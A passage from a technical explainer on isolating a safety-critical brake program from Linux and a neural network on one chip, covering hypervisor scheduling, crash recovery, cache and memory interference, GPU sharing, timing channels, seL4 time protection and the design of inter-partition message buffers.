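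Checking can also be slow. In the RISC-V tests of Jailhouse, an access to the interrupt controller took three processor cycles on bare hardware but up to 16,000 under Jailhouse when the neighbouring Linux was busy. On the 100-megahertz test processor, that is 160 microseconds.

On most Arm chips, interrupts go to the hypervisor first, which delays their arrival at the partition. In four-hour runs on an Nvidia board, *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* reports an average delay of 0.45 microseconds on bare hardware and 1.26 microseconds under Jailhouse. The longest delay under Jailhouse was 5.56 microseconds, with other partitions under load. A brake program's timing analysis has to allow for the longest possible delay, which may be longer than any measured in a four-hour run.

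When Martins and Pinto triggered many interrupts at once, only Xen and Bao delivered them in order of priority. Jailhouse and the seL4 system delivered them in order of arrival, so an urgent interrupt could wait behind less urgent ones for the same partition. Bao and Jailhouse can also send interrupts straight to a partition, which cut the average delay to about 0.21 microseconds, almost the same as on bare hardware. With direct delivery, the hypervisor largely loses the ability to use interrupts itself, but this matters little if it manages no devices.

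Trapping also works for clock, power and reset controls that share a page. The hypervisor leaves the page out of Linux's table. When Linux tries to write to the page, the hypervisor changes only the bits for Linux's devices. A simpler policy is to set the clocks of the critical devices at start-up and refuse all later changes, but this loses some power saving.

Other requests go through firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip. For example, an operating system sends the firmware a request to turn a core off. On RISC-V, Jailhouse intercepts such requests so that they affect only the partition that made them. A request to restart the computer needs the same treatment. If someone types "reboot" in Linux, the hypervisor should restart only the Linux partition and leave the brake program running.

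### Dedicated cores and time windows

Memory tables do not stop a partition from occupying the processor. The hypervisor can either give each partition its own cores or make partitions take turns on a shared core.

Jailhouse and Bao give each partition its own cores, so if Linux enters an endless loop, it uses up only the cores assigned to it. The hypervisor needs no scheduler and has little to do once the partitions are running. In Jailhouse, it still passes on interrupts where the hardware requires it, checks access to shared controls, emulates a few instructions and responds to forbidden accesses.

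Aircraft systems often use time windows instead. ARINC 653, an avionics standard for partitioned operating systems, divides time into a repeating *major frame* and gives each partition one or more fixed windows within it. A timer ends each window whatever the partition is doing, whereas the kernel Rushby described in 1981 waited for a partition to yield. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) states the underlying rule that no partition may use more than its allotted processor time, whatever the other partitions do. The designer fixes the windows in advance, but inside a window the partition's own operating system switches between tasks by priority, as *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026) explains. XtratuM, a hypervisor for embedded systems, also runs partitions in a fixed cycle, while PikeOS, a commercial system, combines time windows with priorities.

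Fixed time windows can delay the response to an interrupt. In a hypothetical schedule, the critical partition runs on one core for the first 3 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond frame, and Linux runs for the other 7. If a radar interrupt arrives 2 milliseconds into the frame, the brake program handles it at once. If the interrupt arrives just after the window closes, it waits 7 milliseconds. If the response then needs 1 millisecond of computing, the brakes receive their command 8 milliseconds after the interrupt. The average wait is 2.45 milliseconds for interrupts that arrive at random times.

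Shorter and more frequent windows reduce the wait. The table compares three invented arrangements on a four-core chip, where the brake program needs 30% of one core.

| Arrangement | Longest wait for a window | Capacity left for Linux | Partition switches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms in every 10 ms | 7 ms | 3.7 cores | 200 |
| 1.5 ms in every 5 ms | 3.5 ms | 3.7 cores, less the extra switching | 400 |
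| A dedicated core | None | 3 cores | 0 |

The dedicated core removes the wait for a window, leaving only the microseconds that the interrupt takes to arrive, but it is idle 70% of the time. Windows delay the response to events whose timing nobody can plan, but they delay work that repeats on a fixed schedule much less. If the brake program's 10-millisecond cycle begins when its window opens, the program never has to wait.

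Time windows also waste processor time, because a partition cannot use the time another leaves unused in its window. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* gives an example for Xen's ARINC 653 scheduler, with four partitions in a 10-millisecond frame. The core is idle for 2 of the first 10 milliseconds, although two partitions have work to do throughout. Later in the example, an event arrives just after its partition's 2-millisecond window ends and waits 8 milliseconds for the next one.

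Time windows make sense when there are more partitions than cores, or when giving each small function a whole core would be wasteful. They also let engineers calculate, before the system runs, exactly when each partition will have the processor. Xen's scheduler rejects a timetable whose windows add up to more than the frame. However, urgent maintenance work by the hypervisor can interrupt a window, so the analysis must account for it.

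One advantage of dedicated cores is that they accommodate changes to a neural network more easily. A retrained network may need more processor time, and with dedicated cores it can take longer without altering the brake program's access to its own core. With time windows, giving Linux a longer window means changing the timetable for every partition. Krodel (2004), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a report for the US aviation authority, says that partitioning may make recertification cheaper, but only if a change does not affect other partitions' memory, the timing of processes or the major frame.

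If the car's chip has four or more cores, dedicating one to the brake program is the better choice. Several small critical functions could share that core in separate time windows, and Linux could run on the other cores. Neither dedicated cores nor time windows prevent interference through shared caches and memory.

A designer who wants dedicated cores must also consider whether anyone still maintains the hypervisor. The scheduling survey found no changes to Jailhouse's code since January 2023, while Bao had a new release in March 2026. Bao assigns each core to a single virtual machine, but *Bao-Enclave* (2022) describes an experimental version that lets virtual machines share a core. Xen supports both dedicated and shared cores, so a team can switch between them without changing hypervisors.

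Most general-purpose schedulers are unsuitable for a core that the critical partition shares with Linux. Xen's Credit scheduler, for example, is designed to divide time fairly. It temporarily raises the priority of a virtual processor that wakes up with some of its share unused, regardless of how critical the partition is, so a network packet that wakes Linux can delay the brake program.

As a compromise, Xen's RTDS scheduler gives each virtual processor a budget of processor time per period. The budget need not fall in a fixed window, so an urgent event may get a quicker response. The designer has to make sure that the budgets fit on the available cores, because Xen 4.22, released in July 2026, does not check this. The developers added a check to the development version that September. None of the ten scheduling methods in the survey has a setting that marks a partition as critical, so the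 designer has to express criticality through cores, windows, budgets or priorities.

### When a partition crashes or hangs

A forbidden memory access is the easiest failure to detect, because it causes a trap. Jailhouse then stops the partition. Quest-V can ignore a forbidden access to a device register or start a recovery procedure.

Most Linux crashes break none of the hypervisor's rules, so they give it no signal. For example, a bug may corrupt Linux's own data and halt the kernel. A hang is harder to notice, because an endless loop consists of legal instructions. On dedicated cores, the hypervisor may not run at all while Linux is stuck.

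Detection therefore depends on noticing that an expected event hasn't happened. In the car, the obstacle-detection program can increase a counter with each report, and the watchdog can raise an alarm if the counter stops. The program that produces the reports should update the counter itself, because a separate program might keep counting after the network had stopped.

ARINC 653 systems have a health monitor for such errors. If a task exceeds its deadline, the operating system raises an exception and the health monitor handles it, according to *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (2015). The designer chooses the response in advance. *On the benchmarking of partitioned real-time systems* (2020) lists shutting down the partition, resetting it, attempting a recovery or ignoring the error as possible responses. The smallest sufficient response is usually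 best. For example, if only the obstacle-detection program has crashed, Linux can restart it faster than the hypervisor could restart all of Linux.

Monitoring inside the hypervisor can also trigger a restart. Nesti and colleagues use a hypervisor called CLARE, which can shut down a virtual machine when its software behaves abnormally and then restore a trusted backup.

In Jailhouse, the Linux in the root cell creates and restarts the other cells. If the neural network runs in the root cell and crashes that Linux, nothing else can restart it, so recovery requires restarting the whole computer, including the brake program. This is another reason to put the network in an ordinary cell.

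To restart the Linux partition, the hypervisor must first stop the partition's cores and then its devices, because the camera interface may still be writing images to the old buffers. The IOMMU keeps those writes out of the brake program's memory, but they could damage the new copy of Linux. After resetting the devices, the hypervisor clears the partition's memory and loads Linux from a copy that the partition cannot change. The critical partition should ignore everything in the shared channel until it receives fresh reports that pass its checks.

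On Martins and Pinto's test board, Linux took 7.7 seconds to start from power-on without a hypervisor, and 12.3 seconds in an ordinary Jailhouse cell. Restarting one partition skips some of those steps, but the partition must also load the neural network. If a restart takes 8 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 110 metres before the partition is running again. The fallback controller must be able to drive or stop the car throughout that time.

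A restart restores the partition's code and initial data, but not what the network had worked out since the last start, such as the paths of nearby pedestrians. The first reports may therefore be less reliable than usual. If the partition can write to its own storage, a restart also does not repair damaged files there or remove a program that an intruder may have left to start with Linux.

A restart does not fix the bug that caused the crash. If an unusual image crashed the camera software, the camera may still be pointing at the same scene when Linux returns, and the same input can cause the same crash. An intruder who got in by sending a particular message can send it again. Discarding old inputs helps if the input that caused the crash was waiting in a queue, and a backup with different camera software might handle an image that the usual version cannot. If neither measure works, the designer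 should limit the number of restarts. For example, after three crashes in a minute, the hypervisor could leave Linux off and let the fallback controller keep the car stopped until someone has found the cause.

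## Limiting interference through shared caches, memory and accelerators

The containment claim for the car depends on Linux not slowing the brake program by more than the margin in the timing analysis. Dedicated cores and memory regions don't ensure this, because both partitions still compete for the same cache, bus and memory chips. An intruder can also use the resulting delays to learn what another partition is doing.

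### Where the partitions meet

A processor core keeps recently used data in a small private cache, in *lines* of typically 64 bytes. If the brake program needs a value that isn't there, the core checks the *last-level cache*, which is larger and which several cores usually share. If Linux has displaced the value from that cache by loading an image, the request is a *miss*, and the cache has to fetch the line from memory, which can take hundreds of processor cycles.

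The cache keeps serving other requests while it waits. It records each outstanding miss in a *miss register* and holds modified lines on their way back to memory in a *writeback buffer*. Both are small, and if either fills up, the cache blocks requests from all cores, including requests for data it already holds. The brake program can therefore stall even when all its data is in the cache.

A request that goes on to memory crosses the interconnect, which also carries traffic from the accelerator and other devices, and joins a queue at the memory controller. Memory chips are divided into *banks*, each of which can open only one row of data at a time. If the brake program needs one row while Linux is using another in the same bank, the brake program must wait for the bank to switch rows.

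Neural networks load this path heavily because they fetch their weights, the numbers set by training, each time they run. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a language model with 8 billion weights, which reads about 15 gigabytes to produce one token (a word or part of a word). The robot control and perception tasks studied in the paper move at most 1.6 gigabytes per cycle. A graphics processor can also have thousands of memory requests outstanding at once, so it tends to crowd out the few requests from a processor core.

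### Measured slowdowns

Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, measured how much a malicious program can slow down another program that shares its cache. On a Raspberry Pi 3, they gave a test program its own core, where it repeatedly read an array that fitted in the shared cache. On the other three cores, they ran a short loop that wrote to every cache line of an array too large for the cache. The loop needed no special privileges, and it made the test program take up to 346 times as long to finish.

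A loop that only read its array had little effect on the same board. A write that misses makes the cache fetch one line and usually write another back to memory, so it uses the writeback buffer as well as the miss registers. To check this explanation, Bechtel and Yun simulated a processor with more than enough miss registers. Its cache still stopped, but for less time when the writeback buffer was larger.

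In the table, the first four rows come from Bechtel and Yun and the last two from Zhang and Ma.

| Machine | Program affected | Competing work | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Loop that reads from the shared cache | Three cores writing to large arrays | 346 times |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Computer-vision benchmarks | The same | 81 times |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Small embedded benchmarks | The same | 5.4 times |
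| Odroid XU4, with more complex cores | Vision and embedded benchmarks | The same | 8 times |
| DGX Spark | Robot perception and data-retrieval tasks | A language model on the graphics processor | 2.5 times |
| Server with an H200 graphics processor | The same | The same | None |

The figure of 346 comes from a program that did almost nothing except use the shared cache. The embedded benchmarks slowed down less because most of their data fitted in the private caches, as a small brake program's data would. But a slowdown of 5.4 times would still stretch 3 milliseconds of work to 16, well past the end of a 10-millisecond cycle.

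The DGX Spark is a small Nvidia computer whose 20 processor cores and graphics processor share 128 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary text generation, with no attacker involved, made the robot tasks on it take 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The same tasks did not slow down on the H200, which has its own memory.

Zhang and Ma traced the delay on the DGX Spark with a program in which each memory access depended on the one before. Its average access time rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds when the graphics processor was busy, but its cache miss rate hardly changed. A program that only did arithmetic did not slow down. The delay therefore arose in the memory itself, and partitioning the cache would not have removed it.

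None of these measurements is an upper limit, because another pattern of accesses might cause longer delays. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) found that the performance of the memory behind a cache strongly affects how well attacks on that cache work, and used this finding to strengthen the attacks on the Raspberry Pi 4 and the Odroid XU4.

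### Dividing the cache

*Page colouring* stops Linux from displacing the brake program's data. A cache consists of sets, and a line's address determines which set it can go into. The number of lines that fit in one set is the number of *ways*. All the lines of a memory page go into the same group of sets, and pages that use the same group have the same *colour*. The number of colours is:

> colours = cache size / (ways × page size)

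A 1 MiB (1,024 KiB) cache with 16 ways has 1,024 / (16 × 4) = 16 colours when pages are 4 KiB. The hypervisor can give the brake program only pages of four colours and Linux only pages of the other twelve. It assigns these pages when it fills in the second-stage tables, so the method needs no extra hardware. The brake program then has 256 KiB of cache that Linux's data can never occupy.

The main drawback of colouring is that it divides the memory in the same proportions as the cache. To reserve a quarter of the cache for the brake program, the designer also has to keep Linux out of a quarter of the memory, although the brake program may need only a few megabytes. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* adds that the regions are all the same size and in fixed positions, so the designer can't adjust them to fit. Colouring also rules out the 2-megabyte pages that make address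 translation faster, because each one contains every colour.

Colouring divides cache space, but the partitions still share the miss registers and the writeback buffer. Bechtel and Yun repeated their attack with the cache divided equally among the four cores. The test program's miss rate fell from 20% to 0.3%, but it ran about as slowly as before. Seven of the eight vision and embedded benchmarks ran slower than without colouring, probably because each had less cache to use.

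Colouring is still worthwhile if the brake program uses the shared cache, because it makes the number of misses easier to predict. Without it, an engineer doesn't know what Linux will displace and has to assume that every access to the shared cache could be a miss.

Some Arm processors can instead reserve whole ways of the cache for particular cores without dividing the memory. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) tested this on three chips and found it less effective on Nvidia's Orin than on a simpler chip, the RK3568. Two of the cache splits tested on Orin slowed a vision benchmark more than leaving the cache undivided did.

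Moving the competing program to another part of the chip worked better. Orin's cores are in clusters, each with its own shared cache, and a program in one cluster had little effect on a benchmark in another. If the chip has several clusters, the designer should therefore give the critical partition a whole one, although this leaves more cores idle. The partition then has the cluster's cache space, miss registers and writeback buffer to itself, but all the clusters still use the same memory.

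### Limiting memory bandwidth

MemGuard, a program for Linux, limits how much data each core can fetch from memory. A limit of 100 megabytes per second allows 100,000 bytes in each 1-millisecond period, or about 1,560 cache lines of 64 bytes. At the start of each period, MemGuard sets a counter in the core to raise an interrupt after that many cache misses. If the interrupt occurs, MemGuard stops the core until the next period.

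MemGuard runs inside the Linux kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel can switch it off. For containment, the hypervisor has to limit memory bandwidth instead, as Nesti and colleagues' hypervisor does, and prevent Linux from accessing the performance counters.

The original MemGuard counts cache misses but not the cache lines written back to memory, so a program that writes heavily can cause about twice the traffic its limit is meant to allow. Bechtel and Yun added a separate, lower limit for writes. On the Raspberry Pi 3, limiting each attacking core to 500 megabytes per second of reads and 100 of writes cut the slowdown from 345 times to 1.34 times. Lowering the write limit to 50 cut it to 1.2 times.

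With such limits, an engineer can calculate a bound on the delay. Suppose three Linux cores may each make 1,560 transfers per millisecond, counting reads and writes together, and each transfer can delay the brake program by at most 50 nanoseconds. Linux can then delay the brake program by up to 3 × 1,560 × 50 nanoseconds, or about 0.23 milliseconds, in each one-millisecond period. If the brake program needs 3 milliseconds when it runs alone, its delayed run can overlap at most six periods. The total delay is therefore at most about 1.4 milliseconds, and the program finishes within about 4.4 milliseconds.

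This bound is only as reliable as the figure of 50 nanoseconds, which is invented here. A real figure must come from analysing the particular chip, and it depends on where the transfers go. A core that sends all its requests to a single memory bank, to a different row each time, makes that bank switch rows continually. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time System* (2026) demonstrates an attack on a single bank and argues that it exposes a basic weakness in existing regulators.

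The designer has to set a single budget for all of memory low enough for the case where every request goes to the same bank. Most programs spread their requests over many banks and interfere less, but they get the same low limit. The paper proposes a separate budget for each bank. A program that uses more banks can then fetch more data in total, while an attacker who concentrates on one bank soon reaches that bank's limit.

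Bandwidth limits barely slow Linux programs that rarely access memory. Most of the benchmarks that Bechtel and Yun ran on bandwidth-limited cores showed no noticeable slowdown. But at 500 megabytes per second, a large neural network such as the language model that reads 15 gigabytes per token would take about 30 seconds to produce each token.

### Limiting the accelerator's traffic

In practice, a network of that size runs on an accelerator, which MemGuard does not control. MemGuard's counters are in the processor cores and do not count the accelerator's requests. Even if the hypervisor stops every Linux core, a job already running on the graphics processor can keep reading memory at full speed.

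The best remedy is hardware that can limit the traffic from each source. Arm has defined such a mechanism, MPAM, but the chipmaker has to include it and the firmware has to enable it. Zhang and Ma found that the DGX Spark's firmware does not enable MPAM and gives software no way to count the traffic at the memory controller, although the machine's Linux kernel had the drivers for both. A designer who plans to rely on MPAM should therefore test it on the actual board before choosing that board.

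Simple ways of slowing the graphics processor did little to speed up tasks on the main processor. The graphics processor's computing cores are in groups called *streaming multiprocessors*, or SMs. Halving the number of SMs available to the language model reduced the tasks' median running time by only 9% and text output by 14%. Lowering the graphics processor's clock speed from 2.4 to 1.1 gigahertz reduced the tasks' running time by 7% and halved the output. Text generation spends much of its time waiting for memory, and even a few SMs can keep the memory busy.

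Zhang and Ma therefore control when the model may run. Producing a token takes about 70 milliseconds, at least as long as the robot tasks' deadlines, so pausing between tokens is too late. Their scheduler can pause the model between layers, each of which takes a few milliseconds and reads a known amount of data. It uses the completion times of earlier runs to estimate how much each gigabyte read by the graphics processor delays each task.

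The scheduler uses this estimate to turn a task's spare time into a budget of bytes. Suppose a task will finish 20 milliseconds before its deadline if nothing interferes, and each gigabyte the model reads delays it by 10 milliseconds. The model may then read 2 gigabytes, enough for five layers, before the task finishes. If several tasks are running, the smallest remaining budget applies.

The table gives some of the results with a language model, a second model that interprets images, and three robot tasks. Each task's deadline is a multiple of the time within which it finished in 99% of runs while the graphics processor was idle. Each cell gives the language model's output and the share of deadlines missed by the worst-affected task. SiGAMMA, an earlier method, occupies the graphics processor with a dummy job whenever a robot task is running.

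| Deadline | No control | SiGAMMA | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9.55 tokens/s, 100% missed | 6.16 tokens/s, 99.98% missed | 4.06 tokens/s, 0.82% missed |
| 1.5 times | 9.55 tokens/s, 99.72% missed | 6.16 tokens/s, 21.5% missed | 7.00 tokens/s, 0.78% missed |
| 2 times | 9.55 tokens/s, 17.27% missed | 6.16 tokens/s, 0.02% missed | 8.44 tokens/s, 0.08% missed |

SiGAMMA stops the models completely but still did badly with tight deadlines. Each robot task has to wait for the dummy job to take over the graphics processor, which probably used up the spare time. With the inference software's own pause controls, which take effect only between complete passes, robot tasks missed 84% of their deadlines at 1.5 times.

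Ripple is useful for a robot that can tolerate a few late results, but it could not support the containment claim for the brakes. It is designed to keep missed deadlines below 2%, whereas the claim allows none. It also relies on the inference software to pause on command. When Zhang and Ma disturbed the system with a three-second copy on the graphics processor, the robot tasks missed more than 3% of their deadlines over the test. An intruder in Linux could start such copies continually.

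The hypervisor could check every job before it reached the graphics processor, but it would then need much of the graphics driver, greatly enlarging the trusted computing base. If the board has no working hardware limit, an accelerator with its own memory is a better choice. Its transfers to and from main memory still need a limit, but its weights no longer travel over the memory path that the brake program uses. Another option is to keep the brake program's code and data in memory that only its core uses, if the chip has any. If neither is possible, the timing analysis has to assume that the accelerator always runs at full speed. If the brake program can't meet its deadline on that assumption, it belongs on a separate board.

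### Sharing the accelerator itself

If only Linux uses the accelerator, the hypervisor can assign it to the Linux partition and let Linux manage it. Interference becomes a problem when the critical partition also uses the accelerator, perhaps to run a small neural network as the output monitor. Ali, Tong and colleagues (2024) consider giving each component its own graphics processor. They note that this largely solves the interference problem but may require too many processors, most of them underused.

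Alternatively, programs can take turns. Bakita and Anderson explain in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* that an Nvidia graphics processor gives each program on a list a time slice, such as 2 milliseconds, then interrupts it and moves to the next. With three programs and 2-millisecond slices, a program may have to wait 4 milliseconds for its turn, plus the time needed to switch. This can delay urgent work, because a new job doesn't normally interrupt the current program.

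Taking turns also wastes capacity. In a test by Bakita and Anderson, an image-detection network used on average only 40% of the SMs on a large graphics processor. Running several programs at once would use the rest, and there are three main ways of dividing the SMs between them:

- Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) limits how much of the processor each program may use but doesn't control which SMs it gets. Two programs limited to 50% each may both land on the same half, and programs that share an SM can run up to 100 times slower.
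- Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into fixed parts. It is available only on expensive data-centre models, its smallest part has 14 SMs, and it slows programs by 6% to 15%.
- The tool nvtaskset, by Bakita and Anderson, uses hardware controls that they found in all recent Nvidia graphics processors. It divides the SMs more finely than MIG, works with unmodified programs and adds less than a microsecond of overhead.

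Programs that nvtaskset confines to separate SMs still share the graphics processor's cache and memory. Bakita and Anderson assume another tool will divide these. Page colouring can divide them, but it requires hard-to-obtain details of how the chip maps addresses. *PairSight* (2026) ran about 7,700 pairs of neural-network operations on separate SMs and identified the shared cache and memory as the main source of interference.

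The volume of memory traffic alone doesn't predict how much one program will slow another. *Mosaic* (2026) ran a simulation program and a memory-heavy program on separate streaming multiprocessors of an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. In some runs, the memory-heavy program moved more data yet slowed the simulation less, because reads and writes affect a neighbouring program differently. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) found no interference between processes running ResNet18, an image-recognition network small enough to leave much of the hardware unused.

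None of these tools would let the critical partition safely share a graphics processor with Linux if an intruder got into Linux. For example, nvtaskset divides the graphics processor between programs on the same Linux system, so it is suitable only for separating programs inside the untrusted partition, as containers are. An output monitor small enough to verify should also be small enough to run on the critical partition's own core.

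### How timing reveals information

If one partition's work changes how long another's takes, the second partition can learn about the first by timing its own work. Memory tables cannot prevent this, because the second partition does not need to read any memory but its own.

Suppose the critical partition takes turns with Linux on one core and uses a secret key to sign messages. An intruder who controls Linux fills the core's private cache with data. The critical partition then runs and displaces some of it. When Linux runs again, the intruder measures how long each piece of data takes to read, and the slow reads show which parts of the cache the signing program used. If the program reads table entries whose positions depend on the key, the pattern of slow reads reveals something about the key. Over many signatures, the intruder may be able to work out all of it.

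Two hostile programs can also use the cache to communicate. For example, a designer may deny internet access to the partition that handles camera images so that nobody can steal the images. A hostile program in that partition could fill the cache to send a one and leave it alone to send a zero. The second program, in a partition with internet access, could read the bits by timing its own memory accesses and then send them out over the internet.

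The claim for the car can reasonably exclude timing channels as long as the brake program has no keys or private data to steal. If the brake program's partition also signs messages or unlocks the car, the designer needs to consider timing channels.

### Time protection

With *time protection*, the operating system or hypervisor prevents timing channels without relying on programs to cooperate. Ge and colleagues developed it for the seL4 microkernel. As Sison describes their principle, any hardware state that one partition can alter and another can detect must be either divided between them or reset before the other runs.

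The last-level cache is large enough to divide by page colouring. The private caches, the branch predictor and the store of recent address translations are too small, and programs in different partitions use overlapping positions in them. If partitions take turns on a core, the kernel therefore has to reset this state at each switch:

1. A timer ends Linux's window, and the kernel takes control of the core.
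2. The kernel clears, or *flushes*, the private caches and the other state on the core.
3. The kernel waits until a fixed time, chosen to allow for the slowest possible switch. This is called *padding*.
4. The critical partition starts.

Padding is necessary because flush time depends on what the partition was doing. Without it, if Linux had modified many cache lines, the core would need longer to write them back to memory and the critical partition would start later. A program in the critical partition could tell from the delay how much Linux had written. The drawback is that every switch takes as long as the slowest one.

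The kernel can also leak information between partitions, because running its code for one partition leaves traces in the cache that another can detect. Trustworthy Systems, the group that develops time protection for seL4, describes on its project page *Time Protection* how to give each partition its own copy of the kernel in memory of its own colours. The group also divides interrupts between partitions. Older separation kernels turned interrupts off, so programs had to check their devices repeatedly.

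Dedicated cores make the flush unnecessary because partitions no longer share a core's private state. However, partitions on different cores run at the same time and still compete for the miss registers and the memory controller, which colouring doesn't divide. On the DGX Spark, memory accesses took more than twice as long when the graphics processor was busy, so a program could probably detect when a neural network was running by timing its own accesses. Bandwidth limits weaken these signals but don't remove them.

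The hypervisor could also close that channel by giving one partition at a time the whole chip, including the accelerator, and resetting everything between turns. A designer who wants secrecy may therefore prefer time windows, even though a dedicated core lets the brake program respond faster. If the computer must provide both secrecy and a fast response, the simplest solution is to keep the keys on a separate security chip.

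### Hardware support and the seL4 proof

Most processors lack the instructions that time protection needs. Sison reports that Ge tested an x86 platform and two Arm platforms and found that none could flush all the state on a core. Some of the features concerned could not be switched off either, so their channels stayed open. The x86 platform could not flush its smallest cache without flushing every other level too, which is very slow. No platform could wait until a fixed time in hardware, but padding in software worked well in tests. Trustworthy Systems concludes that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware.

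Researchers at ETH Zurich have built the missing features into Cheshire, an open RISC-V platform. An instruction called `fence.t` flushes all the state on a core and waits until a set time. Cheshire's last-level cache can also be divided into parts of different sizes, unlike the equal, fixed regions of page colouring, and software can flush each part separately. A RISC-V working group is considering `fence.t` for the standard instruction set. Until commercial chips include it, a designer can reduce timing leaks but shouldn't claim to have eliminated them.

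The proof of time protection is also unfinished. seL4 has proofs that it protects confidential data, but they do not cover timing. In June 2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reported that the team was still proving the key property for an abstract model of the kernel. The team must then show that the property holds for the C code. The work stopped when an earlier grant ran out and restarted after new funding in January 2025.

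The proof aims to show, without calculating times, that while the kernel is working for one partition, it touches only memory addresses that belong to that partition. If the hardware divides or resets its state as specified, the kernel's work for one partition then can't affect how long another partition's work takes. The team first tried to record every address the kernel touched, but this broke the existing proofs in more than 685 places. It now aims to prove the simpler rule that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses for each partition.

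The first version of the proof will cover only partitions that don't communicate. The car's partitions have to exchange obstacle reports, and even a one-way channel through shared memory can leak information from the receiver back to the sender through the cache. Sison lists a proof for communicating partitions as a later step.

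## Designing the channel between partitions

Linux can slow the brake program through shared hardware, but it can influence the program's decisions only through the shared channel. The designer includes this channel because the brake program needs the network's obstacle reports. An intruder who controls Linux will therefore try to attack the code that reads those reports. A good channel design keeps that code short and limits what the intruder can send.

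### Two one-way buffers

The simplest channel is a region of memory that both partitions can read and write, but it lets Linux alter the brake program's messages. If the brake program puts radar readings there for the network, and another critical function later reads them from the same place, that function may get numbers that Linux has changed.

Nesti and colleagues avoid this by using two buffers in their rover. Only the critical partition can write to the first, Safe2Rich, and only the untrusted partition can write to the second, Rich2Safe. A hypervisor can enforce these permissions through the second-stage tables if each buffer has its own pages. The IOMMU's tables need the same permissions, so that Linux cannot use a device to write to Safe2Rich, which it may only read.

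The designer then fixes the size and layout of every message. An obstacle report for the car might have this layout:

| Field | Size | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 4 bytes | Higher than in the last accepted report |
| Number of obstacles | 4 bytes | 0 to 16 |
| Echoed number | 8 bytes | A number that the brake program recently sent to Linux |
| 16 entries, each with distance, direction and speed | 192 bytes | Distance from 0 to 200,000 millimetres, with similar limits on the others |

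Every report occupies all 208 bytes, even when the road is empty. The brake program always copies 208 bytes and never relies on a length from Linux.

The report contains no pointers, which are memory addresses. If the brake program followed a pointer that Linux supplied, an intruder could choose which memory the brake program read. The report also uses whole numbers, because floating-point formats include a special value, "not a number", that makes every greater-than or less-than comparison false. A check that rejects distances greater than 200 metres would accept that value.

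The brake program should also clear the unused bytes in a message before writing it to Linux, because they may hold leftover data from the program's private memory.

The brake program can *poll* for new reports, checking the buffer once per cycle, or Linux can send it an interrupt. Polling takes about the same time however Linux behaves. Interrupts can let the program respond sooner, but an intruder in Linux can send them continually. If each one takes 2 microseconds to handle, 100,000 a second would use a fifth of the brake program's core. A designer who needs interrupts should limit their rate. For example, the brake program can switch the interrupt off when one arrives and switch it on again in its next cycle. The limit has to be in the critical partition or the hypervisor, because an intruder could remove it from Linux.

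A program that polls until a report arrives also needs a time limit. In the rover, a timer limits the polling so that a late answer from the network cannot make the critical task miss its deadline.

### Sampling ports, queues and cyclic buffers

Under ARINC 653, an avionics standard, partitions exchange messages through ports and may not share memory directly. The operating system or hypervisor carries each message between ports, along routes the designer fixes in the configuration. A *sampling port* holds one message, and each new message overwrites the last. A *queuing port* holds several messages and delivers them in order.

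In a *cyclic asynchronous buffer* (CAB), a design from robotics, the writer fills a spare buffer and then marks it as the newest, so the reader can keep using an older message without blocking the writer. *CABpp*, an open-source version by andrejtonev, lists papers from 1989 and 1993 as its sources.

| | Sampling port | Queuing port | Cyclic asynchronous buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader gets | The latest message | Every message, in order | The latest complete message |
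| What happens if the writer is faster | New messages overwrite unread ones | The queue fills, and the writer must wait or discard messages | New messages replace unread ones |
| Best use | Small control values | Events | Large control values, such as lidar scans |

Control values, such as obstacle positions and speed commands, need a sampling port or a CAB because only the latest value is useful. Suppose a queue can hold ten obstacle reports and Linux adds one every 20 milliseconds. If the brake program falls behind and the queue fills, the next report it reads is about 200 milliseconds old. A car at 10 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time. Nesti and colleagues use sampling ports for their pendulum and CABs for their rover.

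A queue suits events because each one matters. If the driver presses a button to request automatic driving and then presses it again to cancel, a sampling port might lose the first press. But even a queue can fill up, and Linux may fail to send an event. It is often safer to turn the event into a value by stating in every message whether automatic driving is requested, so that the next message makes up for a lost one. No function that keeps the car safe should depend on an event arriving from Linux.

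A queue in shared memory also depends on both sides following its rules. Rapita Systems, which makes tools for testing embedded software, lists as one condition for a lock-free queue that the writer never writes to a full buffer, so the writer has to track how far the reader has got. An intruder in Linux can ignore this condition and overwrite unread messages, or set the writer's index to a position outside the queue. The brake program should keep its own index in private memory and check Linux's index before using it. When the brake program is the writer, Linux can stop reading and leave the queue full, so the brake program must discard messages when the queue is full instead of waiting for space.

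### Reading while the other side writes

If Linux updates a report while the brake program is copying it, the copy may combine the distance from one report with the speed from another. Ordinary programs prevent this with a lock, which makes one wait while the other finishes. Huang, Pillai and Shin, in *Improving Wait-Free Algorithms for Interprocess Communication in Embedded Real-Time Systems*, point out that locks make timing less predictable and make one task's execution depend on another's. A lock between partitions would also defeat their isolation, because Linux could crash while holding it and leave the brake program waiting for ever.

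One alternative relies on timing. The writer uses a ring of buffers in turn, with enough of them that it cannot return to a buffer while the reader is still using it. The ring needs N + 1 buffers, where

> N = max(2, ⌈(R − (P − D)) / P⌉ + 1)

R is the longest time the reader takes, P is the writer's period, D is the writer's deadline within that period, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. If P and D are both 20 milliseconds and the reader needs at most 5, then N is 2 and the ring needs three buffers. This works between tasks inside the critical partition, but it guarantees nothing between partitions in either direction, because Linux may write too often or read too slowly.

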